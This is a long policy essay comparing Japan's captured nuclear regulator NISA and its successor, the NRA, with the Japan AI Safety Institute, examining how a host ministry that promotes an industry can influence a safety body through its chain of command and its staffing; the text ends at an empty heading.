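# Safety bodies inside ministries that promote an industry: from Japan's nuclear regulator NISA to AI safety institutes

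## Background: NISA, its successor and the AI safety institutes

Japan has twice faced the question of whether a public body can judge an industry's safety while its parent ministry promotes that industry, first with nuclear power and now with artificial intelligence. From 2001 to 2012, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japan abolished NISA and gave its work to a separate authority. In 2024, the government founded an AI safety institute and placed its secretariat in an agency that answers to METI and to the Digital Agency, the body in charge of digital government.

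A "promoting ministry" is any ministry whose duties include helping an industry grow. A "safety body" is any public body that examines an industry's safety, with or without legal powers.

### NISA inside METI

METI's double role predated NISA. According to *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) study of the Fukushima accident, METI's predecessor was responsible for developing nuclear power as an energy source, while the prime minister licensed nuclear businesses. In 1978, parliament moved the licensing of commercial reactors to the trade minister, who headed METI's predecessor, as part of a reform meant to reassure the public after a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu*. The same reform created the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a five-member body that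 ministers had to consult on safety.

Another accident, in September 1999, shaped the next change. A nuclear chain reaction started by mistake at a small fuel plant in Tokaimura, and two workers died of radiation exposure. The Science and Technology Agency, which oversaw the plant, had not adequately assessed the hazards when it licensed the plant, and had later missed breaches of the licence during inspections.

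A reorganisation of Japan's whole central government took effect on 6 January 2001. It had been in preparation since at least 1998 and was aimed mainly at saving money. It turned the trade ministry into METI and made it responsible for both securing a stable energy supply, including nuclear power, and regulating nuclear safety. Within METI, the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy planned the national energy supply, and one of its departments managed nuclear energy policy. NISA was part of the same agency, so the people who regulated nuclear power and the people who promoted it shared an agency as well as a minister.

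NISA started with 260 staff, about 90 of whom came from the Science and Technology Agency. The IAEA lists its legal functions as covering power reactors, uranium refining, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and waste, as well as explosives, high-pressure gas and mines. None of these functions concerned the growth of nuclear power, which was the job of the agency and ministry above NISA.

The arrangement included an outside check. The NSC had moved from the Science and Technology Agency to the Prime Minister's Office in April 2000, and its staff had grown from 20 to 92. It could require reports from NISA and review NISA's work a second time. In 2007, four years before the accident, an IAEA review mission commended Japan for updating its nuclear safety laws and institutions.

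### The accident and the verdict of regulatory capture

On 11 March 2011 a very large earthquake and then a tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. The Fukushima Daiichi plant, operated by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), lost its outside power supply. Emergency diesel generators started, but floodwater then damaged vital equipment, and the plant lost the power needed to cool its reactors. Fuel melted in three of them.

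Four major Japanese inquiries followed. The Cabinet, the Diet (Japan's parliament), a private think tank and TEPCO each set one up, largely because each distrusted the others, according to *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of their reports. The Diet's commission had the strongest legal position, since it could ask parliament to use its investigative powers to obtain documents. Its ten members included two lawyers, a seismologist, a chemist and a local resident, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*. They held some 900 hours of interviews and hearings with more than 1,000 people and delivered their report on 5 July 2012.

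The commission concluded that the accident was man-made and that its root was regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The commission's chairman restated this finding six years later in *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018). The article's source for the concept is the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and bend it to their own benefit.

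The clearest example of capture in practice concerns earthquakes. In 2006 the NSC revised its guide on seismic design, and NISA and METI then required operators to check their existing plants against it. TEPCO's interim reports of 2009 showed that seismic protection at Units 1 to 4 of the Fukushima plant was extremely limited. TEPCO then decided internally to postpone its final report from June 2009 to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement but tacitly accepted the delay. When the earthquake came, TEPCO had not reinforced Units 1 to 3. No law required operators to bring old reactors up to new standards (back-fitting), and NISA let operators choose whether to take measures against severe accidents. Steady lobbying through the power companies' federation was behind this. TEPCO feared that stricter rules would disrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

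METI's role is less direct in Kurokawa and Ninomiya's account. They argue that NISA's position within a ministry that actively promoted nuclear power denied it autonomy from the start. But the pressure they describe in most detail came from TEPCO, and their account of the seismic checks mentions no order from METI to treat the company leniently. Capture by an industry and influence by a host ministry are different problems, though a ministry that wants the industry to prosper is a convenient route to capture.

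The NSC makes the diagnosis harder still. It was never part of METI, and by 2006 it was in the Cabinet Office, yet its guidelines did not account for a long loss of power at a plant, like the one at Fukushima. Kurokawa and Ninomiya trace this weakness, too, to the NSC's origins in an agency that promoted nuclear power. Another possible explanation is that a safety body can share an industry's assumptions whichever part of government it belongs to.

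Kurokawa is defending his own commission's verdict, but *Lessons From Fukushima* also finds that the four reports largely agree on weak regulatory oversight and the absence of a safety culture. TEPCO's report differed on some points, and the company later withdrew many of its views on accountability. Only the Diet commission held that the earthquake itself might have damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, while the other three inquiries blamed the tsunami. If those three were right, the missing reinforcements are evidence of lax supervision but did not cause the meltdowns. The case for regulatory capture holds either way, because it concerns what NISA tolerated in the years before the accident.

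### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Cabinet had decided in August 2011, well before the Diet commission reported, to take nuclear regulation out of METI. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *A New Organization for Nuclear Safety Regulation*, a government outline of an early version of the plan, says the plan was meant to separate regulation from promotion, bring scattered functions together and strengthen crisis management. World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over* also describes the final reform as a move to separate regulation from promotion.

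The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened on 19 September 2012 and replaced both NISA and the NSC. It is attached to the Ministry of the Environment, but the act that established it provides for its chairman and commissioners to exercise their authority independently. This legal design differs sharply from NISA's. According to the Asahi Shimbun's *Japan gets a new nuclear safety body, now needs to write rules*, the NRA's first large task was to write new safety standards and guidelines for responding to another disaster. The new requirements took effect in July 2013 and included back-fitting.

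Kurokawa and Ninomiya nevertheless call the changes cosmetic, complaining that the NRA has shown too little independence and transparency and that parliament has barely monitored it. "Cosmetic" seems too strong, since the reform introduced back-fitting, and the lack of it was one of their main criticisms of the old system. But the new rules do not show whether the people applying them have become more independent.

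### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Britain's is the largest national institute, with about 200 staff, and much of its value depends on early access to models. In October 2026, after reports that the White House had restricted this access, Britain's AI minister confirmed that the country would keep it (Japan Today, *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). Researchers have not settled how to measure many of the risks, so institutes also develop test methods, as well as comparing results across borders. Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network that has run joint testing exercises, including one on how to evaluate models in different languages.

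The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) dates from 14 February 2024. The EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice that draws on information from METI, places it within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) and says that METI would contribute knowledge and networks it had built up through IPA and a national research institute. IPA, which now also uses the English name Innovation Platform Agency, still houses the secretariat. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations, including IPA, take part in J-AISI's work. METI is therefore one of many participants, though it has a closer connection than most.

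In its July overview the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) sets out three roles:

- to support the government by investigating AI safety, examining evaluation methods and creating standards;
- to act as Japan's hub for AI safety, collecting the latest work from industry and universities and bringing organisations together;
- to help build an international consensus with its counterparts abroad.

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) has so far produced mostly guidance. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists a guide to what a company should check when evaluating an AI system, and another on red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Other guides cover data quality and the response to AI incidents. In September 2025 J-AISI released a free testing tool, including its source code and datasets, so that companies could apply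 the guides without devising every test themselves. Its third role has led to joint exercises and, in October 2026, a first technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart. The workshop drew 30 people over two days, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026).

J-AISI's stated aim is to balance promoting innovation with reducing risk throughout an AI system's life. According to the status report, the institute will "both address risks and drive innovation in the use of AI". Promotion is therefore part of J-AISI's own mission. NISA sat inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power, but its mandate was safety, and nothing in its list of functions went this far. J-AISI's guides for chief AI officers, published in March 2026, are meant to help companies weigh returns on investment against responsible use and make steady progress in adopting AI. One of its working groups, with more than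 30 participating organisations, aims both to spread safety assessment and to promote the use of AI.

There is a reasonable case for combining safety work with promotion. J-AISI's guidance on data quality starts from the premise that people will use AI more if they can trust it. If so, safety work also promotes AI. To some extent the same was true of nuclear power, since an industry with no accidents would have found it easier to build reactors. The two goals conflict when acting on a safety finding would slow adoption or cost a company money now to prevent a harm that may never happen. TEPCO's delayed seismic checks were an example of this conflict.

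### Regulators and evaluators

A regulator is a safety body that can license, order, inspect or penalise. NISA was a regulator because the main nuclear law it administered provided for licences and their suspension or revocation, inspections, fines and imprisonment.

J-AISI is so far an evaluator, a safety body that tests and advises but cannot compel anyone. It cannot demand a model from a developer, stop a release or impose a fine, although a planned revision of Japan's AI law could bring new powers. Its testing is also at an early stage. In March 2026 it had about 30 full-time and part-time staff and planned to start building an environment for third-party evaluation of models. The Cabinet's AI plan of December 2025 calls for roughly doubling the staff and for technical evaluation of AI models.

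This difference limits every comparison between the two bodies. NISA failed mostly by not using its power; it could have pressed TEPCO to reinforce the reactors and did not. J-AISI has no such power. If a host ministry put pressure on it, this would affect which risks it chose to test, how it worded a guide or whether it published an awkward result, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than a missing order. A ministry also has less reason to press an evaluator than a regulator, which can halt a plant the ministry wants to see running by refusing a licence. A bad test result halts nothing unless somebody else acts on it. On the other hand, an evaluator has little besides its credibility, so even the suspicion of influence may harm it more than it would harm a regulator. The evidence is also uneven, because inquiries with hundreds of witnesses reconstructed NISA's conduct after a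 disaster, whereas J-AISI is less than three years old and has been through nothing similar.

A host ministry can influence either kind of body through orders, staff, money and contact with companies. Orders are the most direct channel, because a minister with authority over a safety body may be able to steer or overrule its decisions. Staff who expect to return to an office that promotes an industry have their careers to consider when they judge that industry. Through the budget, the ministry can affect how many experts the body employs and how much it can examine. Finally, a safety body can pick up its host's working relationships with companies and, with them, the industry's view of which risks matter.

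## Who commands the safety body

### The minister above NISA

NISA examined reactors, but the minister of METI had the legal power to license them. NISA's staff assessed an application, the minister consulted the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), and the permit was issued in the minister's name. The minister also judged whether trouble at a plant amounted to a nuclear emergency, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the July 2012 final report of the Cabinet's inquiry into the accident. Before the 1978 reform, power was more spread out. A construction permit needed the trade minister's consent, but the Science and Technology Agency and the Atomic Energy Commission had considerable influence over nuclear decisions, according to the IAEA.

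The minister also chose NISA's head. In August 2011, five months after the accident, Banri Kaieda, then the minister, replaced METI's top civil servant, the head of the energy agency and the head of NISA in one reshuffle. He said he wanted to refresh the ministry. One politician could therefore remove the country's chief nuclear safety official and its chief energy official together, without asking parliament.

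A NISA official with a safety objection could raise it through NISA's head with a minister who was also responsible for the energy supply, or try to bring it to the NSC. The NSC reviewed NISA's work but could not grant or refuse a licence. It also wrote the guides it used in those reviews, according to the chapter *事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項* of the inquiry's interim report.

The IAEA reviewers who visited in June 2007 were fairly content with this structure. They found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency, though they suggested that the law could make this clearer. Their finding did not address NISA's independence from the minister, who was in charge of both. They also recommended that Japan clarify the roles of NISA and the NSC, especially in writing safety guides. The two bodies had quarrelled over one of these guides the year before.

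### The emergency zones of 2006

Each Japanese nuclear plant had an emergency planning zone around it, within which the authorities prepared to shelter or evacuate people. For a plant like Fukushima Daiichi, the NSC's guide set the radius at roughly 8 to 10 kilometres. The calculation behind this figure assumed that all the noble gases in the reactor core and half the iodine escaped into the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. It also assumed that the containment held, so that only leakage got out, with no solid particles such as caesium. It did not allow for several reactors failing at once.

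The IAEA had assumed that the containment might fail, and its standards of 2002 and 2007 proposed two zones. In a precautionary zone, with a recommended radius of 5 kilometres for a large reactor, residents would leave as soon as the operator knew that the core was damaged or soon would be. The IAEA reasoned that an operator can detect core damage fairly early, but nobody can predict when an explosion will break the containment. In the second zone, which would extend to a radius of between 5 and 30 kilometres, the authorities would measure radiation before deciding whom to move.

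An NSC working group met on 29 March 2006 to revise the Japanese guide and at first intended to adopt the precautionary zone. NISA strongly opposed this, arguing that a large release was extremely unlikely in Japan and would not last long, so there was no need to evacuate a 5-kilometre zone immediately. It also argued that people near the plants would feel they had to consider moving away, that the existing measures would look inadequate, and that the public would grow uneasy about nuclear safety. NISA proposed freezing the study, according to emails the NSC released in March 2012, which The Japan Times described in *NISA iced safer nuke evacuation zones* (2012).

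On 25 May 2006, senior people from NISA and the NSC met over lunch. Shizuyo Kusumi, a member of the NSC, told the Cabinet's inquiry that NISA's head, Kenkichi Hirose, said there, "Don't wake a sleeping child." Hirose argued that the public had at last been reassured after the Tokaimura accident and that there was no reason to stir up anxiety again. The Asahi Shimbun also reported his opposition, in *Ex-NISA boss opposed widening nuke plant emergency response zones*.

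The revised guide did not adopt the precautionary zone. The NSC added a sentence saying that early sheltering or evacuation could also be effective, depending on circumstances, and mentioned the zone in an appendix.

Accounts differ on how far NISA was responsible for the NSC's inaction. The Japan Times wrote that it appeared to result from NISA's repeated complaints. Another 2012 newspaper report, *NISA obstructed adoption of IAEA guidelines for nuclear accidents*, held that the new guidelines would have spared residents the confusion of the government's changing evacuation instructions in 2011. According to the inquiry, the NSC did not accept NISA's argument about public fear, but it had its own doubt about the precautionary zone. The idea came from the United States, where operators classify an emergency by plant conditions agreed in advance. Japan had no such system, and the NSC thought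 a zone would not work without one. It decided to wait until international discussion of those conditions had finished. The IAEA published its guidance on 17 March 2011, six days after the earthquake.

The NSC's other, weaker reason for waiting was that Japanese emergency drills already included something like the precautionary zone, so the country could get used to the idea first. In those drills people within 1 to 3 kilometres left before any release, but the planners still assumed that the containment would hold. A member of the working group told the inquiry that the drills had residents leave early because they would not have agreed to leave after a release. In April 2007 an association of prefectures with nuclear plants asked for a change in the appendix because their drills were not based on the precautionary zone.

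The claim about 2011 is also too broad. The 30-kilometre zone hardly came up in the working group, whose members thought the existing zone served almost the same purpose. NISA opposed the 5-kilometre zone but had no need to oppose the 30-kilometre one, since nobody was pressing for it.

NISA's objections and the proposed freeze are well documented. The evidence for Hirose's remark is the memory of someone from the body he was pressing. It is reasonable to infer that the objections contributed to the outcome, though not necessarily that they decided it. There is less support for concluding that METI's wish to promote nuclear power lay behind the objections. No instruction from the minister or the energy agency appears in these accounts, and NISA's officials had their own reasons to dislike the change, which they would have had to explain to anxious mayors. NISA had no authority over the NSC,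 an advisory body in another part of government, but got much of what it wanted by objecting repeatedly.

### The Jogan tsunami and the plutonium fuel

In 869 the Jogan earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan and sent a tsunami far inland. Geologists have traced the tsunami through the sediment it left. One of them, Yukinobu Okamura of a national research institute, told NISA's expert working group in June and July 2009 that the review of Fukushima Daiichi had to take it into account. NISA's assessment of TEPCO's interim seismic report for Unit 5 that July said operators should respond to the research as results came in. In September, TEPCO showed a NISA examiner trial calculations of how high such a tsunami would be at the plant.

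Much of what is known about the months that followed comes from interviews by the Cabinet's inquiry, which had no legal power to compel anyone, according to *Lessons From Fukushima*. Witnesses spoke voluntarily and in private, and the government releases a record only if the witness agrees, as it told them in the Cabinet Office's *ヒアリング記録の開示に関する意向確認への御協力のお願い*. The most important witness was Masaru Kobayashi, who ran NISA's seismic safety office from 30 June 2009. The Cabinet Office's *聴取結果書* (2011) is the 29-page record of his interview on 18 August 2011. *上申書*, a petition to prosecutors by 河合, 保田 and 海渡 (2015), quotes at length from that record and from a second interview that September. The three lawyers wanted TEPCO's executives put on trial and chose quotations to support that. Some passages are also blacked out, including words in the sentence where Kobayashi explains why NISA did not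 consult the NSC.

The background to Kobayashi's story is a plan to run Unit 3 of Fukushima Daiichi partly on mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium. The governor of Fukushima had set three conditions for accepting the plan, concerning earthquake safety, the ageing of the reactor and the soundness of the fuel. According to Kobayashi, the plan's supporters, chiefly in METI's energy agency, wanted NISA to meet the earthquake condition by assessing TEPCO's interim seismic report on Unit 3. NISA normally assessed one such report per site, and at Fukushima Daiichi it had already assessed the report on Unit 5.

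On 23 March 2010 Kobayashi wrote to Yoshinori Moriyama, a senior NISA official, that even a simple calculation put the Jogan tsunami above the level of the plant's grounds, and that TEPCO would probably need a seawall or something like it. The next evening Moriyama emailed Kobayashi and other colleagues to say he had told NISA's head and deputy head that the tsunami was the largest uncertainty in a review of Unit 3. TEPCO planned to load the fuel by August, but Moriyama wrote that once the discussion turned to tsunamis, the review could take a long time and might well end with a demand for new protection. He had warned his superiors that nobody could know what would happen if they were told to go ahead.

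NISA did go ahead, but it left out the Jogan tsunami. It sent the Unit 3 report only to its working group on structures, reasoning that a separate group had dealt with earthquakes and tsunamis during the review of Unit 5. Research on Jogan had advanced since that review, but the structures group never discussed it.

Kobayashi said he objected. Around July 2010, as the review was ending, he urged a section chief, Tetsuo Noguchi, to take the matter to the NSC. Noguchi replied that the leaders of NISA and the NSC had an understanding and that Kobayashi should not interfere. Another section chief, who in practice handled personnel, warned him that he could lose his job. Kobayashi said NISA kept the matter from the NSC because it was in a hurry to get the mixed-oxide fuel into use. He added that Noguchi had earlier worked on the fuel plan at the energy agency and cared more about it than about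 earthquakes.

Moriyama's email is the strongest evidence because he wrote it at the time. It shows that NISA's leaders heard about the tsunami problem a year before the accident, and that their own staff expected a proper review to be slow and possibly costly. It does not show what the leaders decided or why. The evidence for the warnings and the motive is mostly Kobayashi's account, given after the disaster, when any NISA official had reason to want to be remembered as having spoken up. The examiner who met TEPCO has not allowed his interview to be published. When the inquiry asked Moriyama why he had not put Jogan before a panel on new research, he said he did not really know.

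Even so, Kobayashi is a fairly believable witness, partly because he admits to things that reflect badly on him. On 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake, TEPCO showed him calculations in which a tsunami overtopped the site. He told the company that its timetable for protective works was too slow, but he gave no instruction and did not report the meeting to his superiors. He explained that he had felt no urgency.

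The lawyers go further. They infer that NISA and TEPCO were accomplices in postponing the works to save the company money, and that Kobayashi's superiors probably kept him away from the September 2009 meeting at which TEPCO presented its figures. Kobayashi told the inquiry only that he could not remember why he had missed it. Prosecutors declined to charge Moriyama, Noguchi, the examiner and two TEPCO employees with professional negligence. A citizens' panel that reviews such decisions upheld this one in April 2016 (東京第一検察審査会, *議決の要旨*, 2016). The panel stressed that the five had been in a very different position from TEPCO's executives, three of whom were by then under indictment. Its task was to judge the five individuals' criminal liability, a much narrower question than whether the fuel plan had shaped NISA's review.

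No published document shows the minister ordering NISA to disregard the tsunami risk, and if Kobayashi is right, nobody needed such an order. The energy agency wanted a result by summer, a former member of that agency helped to set the agenda, and when one official tried to reach the outside reviewer, his superiors told him to stop. This is much better evidence of a host ministry's influence than the dispute over emergency zones, because the regulator's own staff described a specific promotional goal with a deadline in their testimony. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the accident, because a seawall ordered in July 2010 would probably not have been finished by March 2011, though quicker measures might have helped.

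### The legal design of the Nuclear Regulation Authority

The Cabinet's plan of August 2011 would have put the new regulator directly under the Ministry of the Environment. The act that parliament passed in June 2012 went further and made the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) a commission under Article 3 of the National Government Organization Act. Such a commission belongs to a ministry for administrative purposes but exercises legal powers in its own name, outside the minister's direction. The NRA therefore grants or refuses reactor permits itself. In their 2017 policy brief *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, Katsuta and Suzuki treat this independence as the most important part of the structural reform.

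| Provision | Route of influence it closes |
|---|---|
| Article 3 status | A minister's power to decide a licence or steer a safety review |
| Five members, a chairman and four commissioners, who decide jointly | Pressure on a single head, such as NISA's director-general |
| Appointment by the prime minister with the consent of both Houses of parliament | The METI minister's choice of the chief regulator |
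| Terms of five years | Replacement in a routine reshuffle |
| Dismissal only on limited grounds, such as incapacity or misconduct | Removal for an unwelcome decision |
| Disqualification of people who work for nuclear companies or their associations | An industry seat among the decision-makers |
| Attachment to the Ministry of the Environment | A shared minister for nuclear safety and energy supply |

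Katsuta and Suzuki describe further safeguards. Candidates must declare to parliament any donations from nuclear businesses, and nobody who has worked for such a business in the past three years can join. The no-return rule bars staff from transferring back to offices that promote nuclear power. The reform also defined how far the prime minister may give orders in an emergency, because the prime minister at the time of the accident had intervened too much and caused confusion.

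These provisions thoroughly block the METI minister's ways of influencing the regulator, but they restrict other people less. Requiring the consent of both Houses makes it hard for a minister to act alone, but a governing party that favours nuclear power and holds a majority in each House can appoint whom it likes within the rules. Members may serve a second term, which gives those who want one some reason to avoid annoying the government. The Ministry of the Environment is not perfectly neutral either, because it is responsible for climate policy and reactors produce electricity with very low carbon emissions. Katsuta and Suzuki list political pressure from a pro-nuclear government among the problems that the reform left unsolved.

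The events of 2010 suggest a different kind of gap. The act protects the commissioners, but Kobayashi's post was several levels below theirs, and no rule about terms or dismissal stops a section chief from telling a subordinate to keep quiet. A section chief now has less reason to do so, because the organisation no longer has a fuel plan to deliver for its own minister. Silence is also harder to keep, because the NRA opens its meetings to the public in principle and streams its reactor reviews online. But the reform merged the NSC's work into the NRA, so an official who loses an argument inside the NRA has no second safety body to turn to. The NSC's double check had worked badly, and in 2010 Kobayashi's superiors stopped him from taking the argument there, but he still thought it could be won there. Katsuta and Suzuki note that no independent organisation now evaluates the NRA.

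### J-AISI's two lines of authority

The Cabinet Office leads the council that oversees J-AISI. The council brings together the participating ministries, including METI, the Ministry of Defense and the National Police Agency. It deals with government policy on AI safety and receives reports on J-AISI's plans and results. J-AISI's executive director, Akiko Murakami, chairs a steering committee that handles individual projects and has working groups under it. The secretariat in IPA does the daily work and has three teams, one for strategy and planning, one for evaluation and research, and one for security, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's July 2026 overview.

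Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026), a set of slides that the secretariat presented in January 2026, shows most clearly how J-AISI and the ministries divide the work. The ministries decide the overall approach in each industry they oversee, with technical support from J-AISI. The two share the lead on benchmarks, the standard tests that others will use to judge AI systems, with the ministries responsible for policy and J-AISI for the technical side. J-AISI will also have a supporting role in any certification scheme the government sets up. It leads on misuse and malfunctions, where it investigates and assesses the technology, and the ministries play a smaller part. Its influence therefore lies mostly in how it measures things, so anyone who wanted more lenient assessments of AI products would have good reason to start by trying to influence the benchmarks.

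A METI official who wanted J-AISI to go easy on an industry would have to take account of a council that also includes the police and the health ministry. METI has a stronger connection to J-AISI through IPA, an incorporated administrative agency. Such agencies are public bodies with their own legal personality that carry out government work with some independence from a ministry. Under the general law on these agencies, the minister in charge appoints the agency's head and auditors, sets its goals for a period of three to five years, approves its plan for meeting them and assesses its performance every year. The minister can also dismiss the head, for example for breach of duty or when poor management has damaged the agency's results.

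This is weaker control than METI had over NISA. No minister signs J-AISI's findings, and the same law directs ministers to respect an agency's autonomy in running its operations. But goals can also steer an organisation, though more slowly than orders and less visibly to outsiders. Suppose IPA's goals focused on the number of companies that adopt AI and hardly mentioned the faults its experts find in AI models. IPA's head would then have a good managerial reason to put people on guides for businesses and leave adversarial testing short of staff, without anyone having suppressed anything.

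IPA's own purpose also leans toward promotion. Its Japanese name, 情報処理推進機構, contains the word for promotion, and J-AISI's July 2026 overview uses two English names for it, "Innovation Platform Agency" and "IT Promotion Agency, Japan". The Cabinet Office, at the top of the other reporting line, also has aims besides safety. The government's 2024 innovation strategy named J-AISI as Japan's central institution for AI safety, and the 2025 strategy speaks of balancing innovation through AI with risk management. J-AISI thus answers along both lines to offices that want AI to spread, though along the Cabinet Office's line it also answers to ministries with other concerns.

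Unlike the NRA, J-AISI has no founding statute. No law gives its executive director a fixed term, requires parliament to approve her appointment or limits the grounds for removing her. Proposals to move J-AISI elsewhere or establish it by law are part of the debate over Japan's planned powers over AI developers.

### What the 2012 provisions would do for an evaluator

Article 3 status would do almost nothing for J-AISI as it stands, because J-AISI has no legal powers. A five-member board would help somewhat, but less than it helps the NRA. An evaluator mostly produces measurements, and voting on them adds little. But someone has to choose which dangers to test for and when to publish, and several people are harder to pressure than one.

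The protections for individuals carry over much better. A director who is about to publish a bad result for a national champion needs a secure term as much as one who is about to refuse a licence, and perhaps more, since publishing results is the director's only power. Limits on dismissal would be easy to write into J-AISI's rules. Parliamentary consent seems a heavy requirement for a body with a few dozen staff, though it would give the director a standing that did not come from a single ministry. A bar on people with a stake in the industry is harder to judge, because much of the expertise a testing body needs is in the companies.

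Moving the secretariat out of IPA would take away METI's say over the host agency's goals. It is less certain that the move would make J-AISI's advice more robust, because an evaluator's advice always goes to some ministry, which can push back wherever the evaluator is housed. The NSC is a closer precedent here than NISA. It was an adviser outside METI, but it still could not get a 5-kilometre zone into its own guide over the objections of the agency that the change would have affected.

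NISA would have found it more awkward to push in public. Its emails came out six years later, after the accident, when the argument about waking a sleeping child could no longer persuade anyone. The most useful rule for a body that issues no orders may therefore be a duty, missing from the table above, to publish its findings on a set schedule, together with any written objections from ministries, without needing its host's approval. The NRA's open meetings come closest to this. The rule would need exceptions for J-AISI, because some results would help attackers and some rest on a company's secrets, but it would protect very little if METI or IPA decided the exceptions.

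## Who staffs and pays for it

### Careers that passed through NISA

Many of NISA's officials were METI officials on temporary postings. Japanese ministries recruit their career staff young and move them to a new post every few years, so these officials regulated reactors between other jobs in the ministry, sometimes in the energy agency. METI decided where they went next. An official who held up one of the energy agency's projects could expect to work later with, or even for, the people who had wanted it. Some officials also took jobs at power companies when they retired. Kobayashi's account of the 2010 fuel plan, including the warning about his job, fits this pattern.

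Rotation also left NISA short of expertise. In 2022, at his first press conference as head of the NRA's secretariat, a former METI official named Katayama described how this affected the response to the March 2011 accident. When the accident happened, he ran NISA's planning and coordination division, his first job in nuclear regulation, and led the coordinating group in its emergency response centre. NISA had manuals, but Katayama said he had not properly understood the basic principles of protecting residents from radiation, and that NISA made no organised effort to teach them. The official plan relied on one computer system to predict how an accident would develop and another to work out which areas needed protection. When this method failed, he and his colleagues had to start from scratch and could not come up with a plan.

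Managers who don't know an industry can end up favoring it even if they aren't biased toward it, because they have to rely on people who do know it. Many of the people who knew Japan's reactors best worked for the companies that ran them. Katayama still sees some value in rotating staff. He told reporters that nuclear regulation is a narrow field and that officials need to see something of the wider world to become good administrators. The problem at NISA was that staff also rotated through the energy agency, which promoted nuclear power.

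### The rule against going back

The 2012 act dealt with this through the no-return rule in Article 6 of its supplementary provisions. To keep regulation independent, the government may not transfer staff of the NRA's secretariat, at any level, to an administrative body that promotes nuclear power. For the first five years, until September 2017, it could make an exception if it had an unavoidable reason, taking into account the person's motivation and aptitude.

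The environment committee of parliament's lower house added a request that the government respect the spirit of the rule as far as possible even during the five years. Its upper house counterpart was more worried about recruitment, and asked the government to apply the rule without damaging people's motivation. The rest of Article 6 reflects the same worry, calling for a pay scale that rewards expertise, opportunities to study abroad, a training centre, and active hiring from universities, research institutes and companies in Japan and overseas.

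The upper house had reason to worry. In September 2015 Yasuhiro Shimizu, then head of the secretariat, told the officials reviewing the reform that he saw no prospect of finding enough mid-career staff, especially people with administrative experience (Shimizu 2015, *3年以内の見直しについて（回答）*). He wrote that a continued shortage could harm safety, and asked for a steady supply of people from other ministries, in considerable numbers. The NRA had started recruiting graduates directly in fiscal 2014 and gave them two years of introductory training, but they were far from ready to fill the mid-career gap.

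Shimizu also revealed that three years after the NRA opened, the government still had to decide which offices the rule counted as promoting nuclear power, and whether an official could reach one by way of a post somewhere else. He promised to put both questions to the commissioners soon. The answers matter because much of METI has nothing to do with reactors. If only the nuclear offices count, an NRA official can still hope for a good career in METI, where senior people may remember who was difficult as a regulator. A rule covering the whole ministry would remove that hope, but it would also discourage METI officials from coming to the NRA.

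The NRA still borrows staff. On 1 October 2025, it had eight managers on loan from other ministries, and two of its own managers were working elsewhere in government, according to its annual figures on managers. The figures do not separate METI from the other ministries.

### METI officials at the top of the NRA

The rule restricts where officials can go, but not where they come from. Katayama took over the secretariat on 1 July 2022. At his press conference three days later, a reporter from the Kyodo news agency pointed out that the secretariat's top three posts (head, deputy head and chief technical official) had all gone to people with a METI background, and asked whether the NRA was about to shift toward promoting nuclear power.

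Katayama did not dispute the description. He said that the three people with the right seniority happened to have this background, and asked the public to judge them by what they did. He said he had done no promotional work since joining the NRA and did not intend to start. He had also stopped going to reunions of the officials who joined METI in the same year as he did. He had moved from NISA when the NRA opened, and his later jobs included more than four years running radiation protection and the security of nuclear material, followed by three as deputy head.

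None of this broke the no-return rule. Katayama's career is even an example of what the rule was meant to achieve, since he had spent a decade on the regulatory side and his social ties to his old ministry were weakening. But his remark about seniority suggests that people who began their careers in METI will remain obvious candidates for the top jobs until the NRA's own graduate recruits, the first of whom joined only in 2014, are old enough.

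Within weeks, the new leaders could be judged on how they handled a proposal to let reactors run longer. After the accident, parliament had limited a reactor's life to 40 years, with one possible extension of up to 20, in the law that the NRA enforces. On 24 August 2022 the prime minister called for longer lives. By the NRA's account, it became involved a month later. METI's nuclear policy committee discussed the idea on 22 September, and on 28 September the NRA's new chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, asked for the energy agency to explain it to the NRA. On 5 October the commissioners heard the agency's plan, accepted that the limit would move into the Electricity Business Act, which METI administers, and told their secretariat to study the consequences.

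Hajime Matsukubo of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group that opposes nuclear power, disputes this account, citing documents from a whistleblower. In his December 2022 analysis, he argues that the secretariat was working on the change before the commissioners asked it to. On 1 September, almost four weeks before Yamanaka's request, it gave three officials additional posts to work on the change.

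The secretariat began preparing for a change in its own law before the commissioners, who hold the legal power, had discussed the matter in public. This is more serious than the preparation itself, which involved only three postings and was natural once the prime minister had announced the change. It does not show that the METI backgrounds of the top three played a part, since officials from another ministry might have done the same under the same political pressure. The NRA's response was to publish, in principle, the records of its meetings with offices that promote nuclear power, which its review of fiscal 2022 presents as a way to show that its decisions are independent. This was a sensible remedy for a gap in the no-return rule, which stops people from moving to the energy agency but not from talking to it.

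### Staff on loan from nuclear companies

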